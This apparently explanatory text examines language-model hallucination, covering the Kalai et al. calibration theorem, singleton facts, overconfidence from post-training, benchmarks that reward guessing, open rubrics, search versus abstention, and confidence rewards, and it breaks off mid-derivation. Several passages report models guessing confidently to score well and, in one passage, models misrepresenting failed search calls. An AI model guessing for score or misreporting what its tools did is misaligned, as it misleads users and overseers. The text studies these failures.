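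Researchers who study automatic summaries also distinguish support from truth. Many of them call any detail a hallucination if the original article doesn't support it, and some call it a "factual hallucination" if it is also true. For instance, if an article reported a flood on the Oker without mentioning Braunschweig, a summary's statement that the river flows through Braunschweig would be true but unsupported by the article.

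The two definitions also disagree about a false statement that has evidence behind it:

| Answer | Hallucination if that means "false"? | Hallucination if that means "unsupported"? |
|---|---|---|
| "3 July" for Kalai's birthday, guessed | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai's real birthday, guessed | No | Yes |
| "Paris" for the capital of France, learned in training | No | No |
| A misprinted birthday, copied from a web page | Yes | No |

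The answer "Paris" counts as supported here because it depends on evidence from the model's training data. A stricter rule would accept only evidence in a document supplied with the question. That makes sense for a summary, which is supposed to report what one article says, but for ordinary questions it would classify nearly every correct answer a chatbot gives from memory as a hallucination.

As the lucky guess and the misprint show, a statement can be ungrounded or false without being both. A lack of evidence limits how often a model can be right, but the limit depends on the question. If a model guesses the birthdays of 365 people, it will get about one right on average, so there are about 364 hallucinations if the term means false answers and 365 if it means ungrounded ones. If it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, the counts are about 500 and 1,000.

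The text-only model that beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays often gave correct diagnoses without any evidence from the patients' lungs. Those diagnoses are hallucinations under some definitions but not others. A test that counts only correct answers can't distinguish this model from one that reads X-rays.

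## Is hallucination a failure of calibration?

DeepSeek-V3 had no evidence about Kalai's birthday, but it gave a date when it could have answered "I don't know". The calibration view is an attempt to explain why. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces models that guess, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. They first posted this argument in September 2025 and published it in Nature in April 2026. Their account of pretraining rests on a theorem that applies even if every sentence in the training text is true.

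### Generating and recognising true statements

The theorem connects how often a model generates false statements with how well its probabilities separate true statements from false ones. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Their sizes are $|V|$ and $|E|$. Training texts follow a distribution $p$, which gives errors no probability. The model learns a distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability $\hat{p}$ gives to texts in $E$.

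Now suppose somebody uses the model as a classifier. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$. The classifier accepts a text if $\hat{p}(x)$ is above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Its misclassification rate is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \big|\hat{p}(T) - p(T)\big|$$

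Here $T$ is the set of texts the classifier accepts, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates a text from $T$ and how often a training text comes from $T$.

The proof has separate cases for accepted errors and rejected valid texts. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so accepting it adds that amount to the misclassification rate. The classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is twice that amount. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

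Each valid text $x$ makes up $p(x)/2$ of the test, so doubling the misclassification rate from rejected valid texts gives the share of training text that the classifier rejects. The model generates rejected texts as often as they occur in training, to within $\delta$. Very little of that output can be valid, because at most $|V|$ of the rejected texts are valid and the model assigns each a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. Adding the errors that the classifier accepts gives the theorem.

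For the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentions, one date is valid and 364 are wrong. If a model gives each date a probability of 1/365, all of them fall just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies only the valid date, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Since $T$ is empty, $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is therefore at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

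### Why training makes δ small

The theorem has force only when $\delta$ is small. Suppose that 60% of a model's output falls in $T$ but only 50% of training text does, so that $\delta$ is 0.1. Engineers could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every text in $T$ by a factor $s$ slightly below 1 and rescaling so that the total is still 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the average pretraining penalty $L$ is

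$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat{p}(T) - p(T)$$

and the size of this slope is exactly $\delta$. Unless $\delta$ is zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the penalty. Pretraining adjusts a vast number of parameters to lower the same penalty, so it should find an improvement this simple.

A small $\delta$ is a weak form of predictive calibration. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero, even though it couldn't distinguish likely texts from unlikely ones.

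Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply similar reasoning to the meaning of answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a base model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, giving less probability to the answers in the largest group on those questions would reduce its training penalty, so pretraining should remove the mismatch.

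Nakkiran and colleagues ran about 650 experiments on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Calibration failed on maths problems when base models wrote out their reasoning first. On school word problems, their most common answer was then almost always right, but it appeared in a smaller share of the samples than that accuracy warranted. The researchers had predicted that reasoning could disrupt calibration, because a model can't estimate how its answers will be distributed before it has worked through the problem.

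### Facts that appear once

How often the classifier fails depends on the subject. Kalai and colleagues work out the rate for "arbitrary facts", where each question has one right answer, chosen at random from equally likely options, and no other fact helps predict it. A question is a singleton if it is answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$.

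Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this result. If someone reads 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear in none of the others, then about 20% of further notices will be about people new to the reader. A model can memorise the 200 dates it saw once, so its unavoidable errors are about the people it never saw.

In the supplement to the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining that somebody chooses the unseen people's birthdays after training has finished. This changes nothing, because the model would have been the same whatever those dates were. For these people, the classifier therefore does no better on average than a coin toss. Doubling its 50% failure rate, as the theorem requires, gives back the whole share of unseen people. With a probability of at least 99%,

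$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The term with $N$ allows for chance in which examples the training data contain.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It memorises every answer in the training data and spreads its guesses evenly over the options when it has seen none. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a $\delta$ of zero, the figures are:

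| Training examples | Deduction for 364 wrong dates | Deduction for chance | Lowest possible error rate | Memorising model's error rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With 100,000 examples the lower limit is below zero, so it excludes no hallucination rate. The rule of thumb that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. The constants are the same in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues as in Nature. The 35 comes from the term $6\ln(300N)$ in the proof, where $6\ln 300$ is about 34.2 and is rounded up.

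Country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is zero and the formula sets no lower limit on errors about them. Models rarely get them wrong. But a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors. The titles of real papers also tend to appear many times, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

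Models can also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either "2" or "3", but the correct answer is 1. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, counted correctly by spelling the word out. The singleton result does not cover these errors, but the classification theorem does, because a model that is poor at a task will misclassify answers to it.

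The singleton result partly supports the grounding view in the case of strangers' birthdays, which the base model gets wrong because its training text contains no evidence about those people. The two views differ over what the finished assistant should do when it lacks that evidence.

### Which kind of calibration?

The theorem seems to undermine the calibration view, because a base model with good predictive calibration has to make errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude in Nature that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated", yet they also want models to be better calibrated.

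The two statements use "calibration" in different senses. In the theorem, a calibrated model generates each kind of text about as often as people write it. Obituaries give dates of birth and seldom describe them as unknown, so a model that imitates them will give a date even for someone it has no information about. Kalai and colleagues ask for behavioural calibration, in which the model answers only when it is likely enough to be right.

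Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of eight famous people and has never seen those of two strangers. Training text mentions all ten people equally often and always gives a date, and neither stranger was born on 1 January. The model could treat the strangers in three ways:

| Response about the two strangers | δ | False answers across all ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 0 | about 20% |
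| Always says 1 January | 0.2 | 20% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0% |

Becoming certain of 1 January damages predictive calibration as much as abstaining does, because either way a fifth of the model's output matches no training text. A model has to depart from its training text to avoid errors about strangers, but of these two departures, only abstaining removes the false answers.

Hallucination is therefore a failure of behavioural calibration, and it can occur even when predictive calibration is good.

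A model can also state calibrated confidence and still hallucinate. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score on this measure if it answered every question wrong and gave its confidence as 0% each time. If its answers were all right instead, the same stated confidence would give it the worst possible score.

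### Can miscalibration reduce false statements?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons, calibration and false output. They first trained a very simple language model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact gave an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase fits the theory. A slope of about half is also compatible with the theory, because miscalibration rose too and the formula subtracts miscalibration.

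Miao and Kearns then trained four small neural networks on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts were singletons. They also deliberately made some networks miscalibrated by repeating a few training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in T5-Small's training, that network's rate of false statements fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, whereas it would have kept improving with ordinary training.

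The repetition made the network more likely to generate facts it had learned well, so it wrote less often about subjects where it would have had to guess. This is useful if the prompt leaves the subject open. It wouldn't help somebody who asks about a particular person the network has learned little about, because the network has not learned to abstain.

The 40% figure also does not hold for other model designs. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of modern chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased false statements, while repeating them early reduced false statements by 8% to 10%.

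*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with the simple model and found only a modest, uneven reduction in false output. Adding random noise to the model, as engineers do to protect the privacy of people in the training data, made false output steadily more common. Both changes disturb calibration but have opposite effects, which supports the point of the ten birthdays example that false output depends on where the probability goes.

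The evidence from Miao and Kearns is also less independent than it might seem. The initials and employers listed for the reviewers of their published paper match those of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original version of the theorem in 2024.

### What post-training does to confidence

To abstain at the right times, a model needs a usable estimate of whether it is right. Base models often have one, but post-training can damage it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the post-trained models they tested were overconfident.

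Calibration also differed between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example answers. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, was much less well calibrated. This method uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Pretraining and training on example answers use the same penalty, which rises steeply when a model is confident and wrong. Direct preference optimisation has no equivalent penalty.

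Human preferences may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research by Leng and colleagues on reward models, the programs that score answers during much of post-training. These programs often scored confident answers higher, whether or not the answers were correct, which trained the language model to be overconfident.

*The Alignment Paradox* found that post-training multiplied the number of high-confidence factual errors by 10 to 35 across five families of models. The base models may already have made some of these errors with less confidence, so post-trained models aren't necessarily wrong 10 to 35 times as often. Limiting how far preference training could separate the scores of competing answers reduced high-confidence errors by up to 35%.

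A model with good probabilities would still state falsehoods if it always answered, and so would one that was willing to abstain but badly overconfident. The base model has good probabilities but always answers, and post-training can add the overconfidence.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best choice. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than it would get for abstaining.

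A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right and a wrong answer costs 3 points. Its average score for answering is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

and its score for abstaining is 0. Without the penalty, answering would earn 0.6. The model knows exactly as much in both cases, but the best response is different. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula and the Nature version both make it 3.)

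Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses an AI judge to score responses on a ten-point scale. The judge's instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain hallucinations, so an invented answer could still outscore an honest refusal. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% to 16.0%), although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

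Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a technique that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions can seem to make a model worse. This is a plausible explanation for why guessing persists, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it directly, which would mean training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

The proposed remedy is the "open rubric", a question that includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams in India use them. But most AI tests that penalise errors don't include the penalty in the prompt, so the model can't adjust its caution to match. If the rules give "I don't know" 75% of the credit for a right answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer.

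Stating the scoring rule also makes comparisons fairer. When the question said that only right answers counted and invited a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and beat o4-mini by 21.8% to 20.2%. Testers can also audit behavioural calibration easily by varying the threshold and checking whether the model's abstentions and errors change as they should. Kalai and colleagues accept the drawback that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question.

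### Four models and 4,326 questions

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first, and if not, it abstained. When the question set no penalty for errors, abstaining had no benefit, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

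The table gives the average score per question without and then with the check:

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
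| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy. GPT-5 lost 7 points, although, judging by the scores, its wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the question included the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. But the small gains with no penalty came from choosing between two answers, so they are not evidence that abstaining raises accuracy.

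Stating the rule also changed how the models behaved without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

This is strong evidence of poor behavioural calibration, because the models were told the penalty for a mistake and still answered too often. It may exaggerate the problem in everyday use, though. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models, so a level of confidence that suits ordinary trivia would be too high for this test.

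Like semantic entropy, the check can't detect an error that a model makes every time.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but any real collection has some. Kalai and colleagues reply that real errors should make a model less accurate, so their limit is conservative. This reply is convincing for base models, which can repeat misconceptions from their training text as well as invent facts.

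Treating facts as arbitrary is also an idealisation, since most real facts are connected to others. But weak clues still leave most guesses wrong. If an article gives a person's star sign, that narrows their birthday to about 30 dates, and a model that guessed among those would be wrong about 29 times out of 30.

A more serious problem is that the version of the theorem for questions assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that one may expect even more errors when it fails. But the mismatch could also reduce errors. If most users ask about famous people and most singletons are in obituaries of private citizens, the training data could have a high singleton rate while the model is rarely asked about those citizens.

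Errors that contradict a supplied document need a different explanation. If a model has a web page with Kalai's birthday in its context and gives another date, the singleton rate is irrelevant because the page contains the answer. The wrong date could count as an error under the general theorem, but the theorem would not explain why the model failed to use the page. Abstaining would avoid the falsehood, but giving the date on the page would be better.

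In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search may not prevent errors that contradict the prompt. They add that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing useful. That is true, but it only covers cases where the model lacks a useful document. The grounding view better explains why a model misreads a document it has.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

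The classification theorem proves errors unavoidable only for a model that imitates its training text closely and lacks some of the facts. A program that looks up answers in a stored list, uses a calculator for arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

Xu and colleagues claim to prove that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) examine this proof in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. The proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard method in the theory of computation. Xu and colleagues put all possible language models in a numbered list and assign each possible input to one model, so that every model gets infinitely many inputs. They then define the truth so that the assigned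 model's output is always wrong. Every model therefore fails infinitely often, however good its training was.

One of the models on that list replies "I don't know" to everything. For the argument to hold, that reply must also be wrong on infinitely many inputs, so some abstentions count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as valid, so the two conclusions rest on different definitions of hallucination and don't conflict.

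Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal proof but argue that it can't explain the errors people see in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can be extremely rare. If half of the questions users ask are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three, and so on, then only about one in a million is longer than 20 words, even though there are infinitely many possible questions of that length.

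There is a proof that, with enough accurate training data, the probability of hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes. The proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns an empty reply to any question it has not seen. With enough data, the program has seen almost every question that anyone is likely to ask.

This requires an impractical amount of data. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters, and the requirement grows exponentially with the length of the question. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could do much better without assuming something about language or the facts. They use the program to argue that when a real model hallucinates, it does so because of its data or its algorithm, not because of the limits of computation. They don't offer the program as a practical design.

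The singleton result fits this. If the training data covered nearly every question many times, there would be almost no singletons and the lower limit on errors would disappear. Real training data cover facts such as birthdays far less often, so a model that always answers will keep making mistakes about them.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The program with a fixed list of answers avoids false statements by limiting its range to the sentences stored in it.

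## Which helps more, outside evidence or better abstention?

A developer could stop a chatbot from giving false birthdays by connecting it to a search engine or by training it to say "I don't know". If hallucination is a failure of grounding, search should remove most of the false answers even if the model guesses as readily as before. If it is a failure of behavioural calibration, better abstention should remove them even without new evidence.

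Counting only false answers makes outside evidence and better abstention look more alike than they are. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and 600 wrongly. Perfect search would give the user 1,000 right answers. Perfect abstention would also remove every false answer, but the user would still have only 400 right ones.

### The same model with and without search

The clearest comparison comes from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Without web access, GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, according to Wizwand's table of published scores, *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. With web search, it answered 95.1% correctly, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). Search therefore cut wrong answers from 40% of the questions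 to at most 4.9%. More abstention can't explain this drop, because the model abstained on 5% of the questions without search and at most 4.9% with it.

SimpleQA suits search because each question has one short, undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. In the first three areas, an AI judge looked up the source the tested model cited for each claim, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, the judge flagged any response that contained an invented package or function.

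| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where reasoning helped more. GPT-5.2's rate on those questions was 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 33.5% at the default setting. Some of the legal questions come from bar exams and describe a case in detail, so a model can improve by reasoning more about the details in the question, as it can in maths.

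These rates measure whether a source supports a claim, which is stricter than measuring whether the claim is true. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to cite from memory. This partly explains why GPT-5.2 Thinking has a rate of 38.2% in the table, while OpenAI reports less than 1% for the same model with browsing. OpenAI counted factual errors, and its prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations about subjects such as tax and current events.

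Models with the same kind of access to the web can still differ widely in how often their claims are incorrect. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's.

### Why errors remain with search on

Sometimes a search fails and leaves the model without evidence. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which failed retrieval caused 38.8% of the errors. Another 32.7% came from pages that were on the right topic but didn't answer the question. Abstaining could have prevented the errors that followed a failed search. To avoid the errors from on-topic pages, a model has to detect when a page doesn't contain the specific evidence it needs.

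The same researchers altered some questions to include a false premise. Grok 4 handled 70% of these correctly, at least 15 points more than any other model. GPT-5 got 19% right, while random guessing among the six options would have scored about 17%. A search engine can return pages for such a question, but no page can contain a right answer, so the model has to reject the question.

Fan and colleagues distinguished invented sources from real sources that didn't support the claim. On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share with unsupported content fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

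In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn titles more easily than details because titles appear on many web pages, while most details appear only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude did. So some of these errors are failures of grounding even though search was on, because the model found the right document but couldn't read it.

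A conversation can also supply false evidence. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later ones. The model's input included its earlier answer, and it used the invented source as if it were real, much as the system in the thermometer example used its own guess of 21.5 degrees as a reading.

Supplying the documents directly avoids the problem of finding them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a test in which models answered 150 questions about facts in a large collection of documents and 150 about facts absent from it. The researchers ran the test eight times on each of four sets of questions.

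| Model | Right, when the documents contain the fact | Fabricated, when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models in the table is about 10 points for finding a fact and 37 points for recognising that it is missing. DeepSeek-V3.1 found slightly more facts than GLM-4.6 but fabricated nearly twice as often. A model can therefore be good at using evidence but poor at abstaining when the evidence doesn't contain the answer.

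### When the prior outweighs the document

Even a model that has the right document can give the wrong answer. Suppose that training has left a model 99% sure that the river in Braunschweig is the Oder, with 1% on the Oker, and that the model then reads a page that names the Oker. If the model treats such a page as 20 times more likely when the Oker is the right answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{Oder}\mid\text{page})}{P(\text{Oker}\mid\text{page})} = \frac{99}{1}\times\frac{1}{20} = \frac{99}{20}$$

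The model still gives the Oder an 83% chance. If it treated the page as 1,000 times more likely, the Oder's chance would fall to 9%.

Web pages do contain mistakes, so a factor of 20 could be reasonable. The mistake may be the model's initial 99%. If the model had started with 60% on the Oder and 40% on the Oker, the same page would have reduced the Oder to 7%. In this case, becoming certain without evidence does cause errors, as it did for the person who had cut their variance to 0.01 before reading the thermometer.

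Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turns this idea into a measurement called "uptake":

$$U = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(A\mid Q,C)\,\|\,P(A\mid Q)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the document and $A$ is the answer. Uptake measures how far the document moved the model's probabilities. Suppose that without the document, a model gives the Oder 50%, the Oker 30% and the Oste 20%. If the document raises the Oker to 98% and leaves the others at 1% each, uptake is 1.57 bits. If the probabilities only move to 45%, 36% and 19%, uptake is 0.01 bits, and the model is still following its prior.

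Bhatt combined uptake with other signals, such as whether a claim still followed from the document after rewording. On 200 examples, half of them hallucinations, a fixed combination had an AUROC of 0.80, and the best trained classifier reached 0.87. A version of uptake that gives extra weight to names and numbers contributed most to the classifiers. Measuring how similar the model's explanations of a claim were to one another didn't help, apparently because a model can justify a false claim as coherently as a true one. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

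Low uptake can also be harmless. If a model already assigns 99% probability to "Paris" as the capital of France, and an encyclopedia raises this to 99.9%, uptake is again about 0.01 bits, although the answer is right and the encyclopedia supports it. Uptake can also be high when the answer is false, if the model copies a misprint. Uptake therefore measures how much the answer depends on the document, not whether it is true.

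Making models depend more on what they read would also expose them to bad evidence. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) tested three small or older models with false claims, such as that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. Adding an invented attribution, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim", raised the hallucination rate of every model. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest rate without attributions.

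### What better abstention achieves

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models that answered SimpleQA without search: o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-mini. The table adds the scores of the larger GPT-5-thinking:

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5-thinking with search | 95.1% | at most 4.9% | at most 4.9% |

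GPT-5-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and was only two points less accurate. The accuracy gap was 4.6 points in the test that Kalai and colleagues reported in Nature. If o4-mini had abstained on a random half of the questions, its accuracy would have fallen by about 12 points. GPT-5-mini must therefore have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, unless it could have answered many more questions correctly than o4-mini.

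A model with more knowledge doesn't necessarily make fewer false statements. GPT-5-thinking had far more knowledge than GPT-5-mini but gave more wrong answers, because it answered nearly every question.

Search still did better than abstention on this test. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 52% of the questions and was wrong on another 26%. With search, GPT-5-thinking was wrong on at most 4.9%, although it may have been just as likely to guess when unsure.

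The two small models differ in more than their willingness to abstain. Kalai and colleagues reported a cleaner test in Nature, comparing the same model with and without a check that makes it abstain if its two answers disagree. With the check, GPT-5 gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, and abstaining loses $R$ right answers and removes $W$ wrong ones. Abstaining then raises the score when the penalty is above $R/W$ points. This threshold is about 0.23 for GPT-5 with the check, and about 0.04 going by the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

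Newer models can abstain less than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, about half of the extra answers were right. That accuracy would be acceptable in a quiz but not in a medical record.

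Developers also test abstention by breaking a model's search tool. OpenAI found that when every browser call returned an error, GPT-5.2 Thinking misrepresented what had happened 9.1% of the time. In a similar test, OpenAI (2026) found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that search was unavailable. Neither model could search, so access to evidence can't explain the difference.

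### Invented microbes and obscure papers

Questions about things that don't exist test abstention more purely, because neither knowledge nor searching can supply a correct answer. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 names for bacteria. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", some were invented Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*, and others combined an invented word with part of a real name, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*.

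They asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and told them to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real. The models gave a rating in 33.6% of 11,399 responses. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Allowing a model to abstain did not always make it do so. Llama-3-8B rated 98% of the names under a short prompt and 97.5% under a longer one that explicitly told it to answer "NA" for unreal names. A third prompt, which also described in detail what each rating meant, reduced the share it rated to 74%.

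Claiming limited knowledge of *Mycobacterium ferrum* is a milder error than inventing facts about it, especially since *Mycobacterium* is a real group of bacteria. The test also can't penalise too much caution, because "NA" was always the right answer. GPT-5-nano gave "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models did. On SimpleQA, where the questions have answers, the reasoning version of GPT-5-nano answered 31% wrongly and only 11% correctly, according to Wizwand. Although it rejected invented bacteria, it evidently still guessed about real subjects.

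Fan and colleagues found the same contrast within one experiment. They asked models identically worded questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training data to make a guess seem worthwhile, but too few to make it right.

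Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on abstention. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' answers against a fully specified artificial world, which in one version is a computer terminal. Reasoning models hallucinated on 5.9% to 21.0% of the terminal questions, and standard models on 26.3% to 56.5%. But where reasoning made results worse, it mostly reduced abstention and did not affect the recall of facts. Kimi-K2.6 hallucinated on 73.1% of the questions that tested how models handle uncertainty.

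### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose that the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and that $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One possible reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

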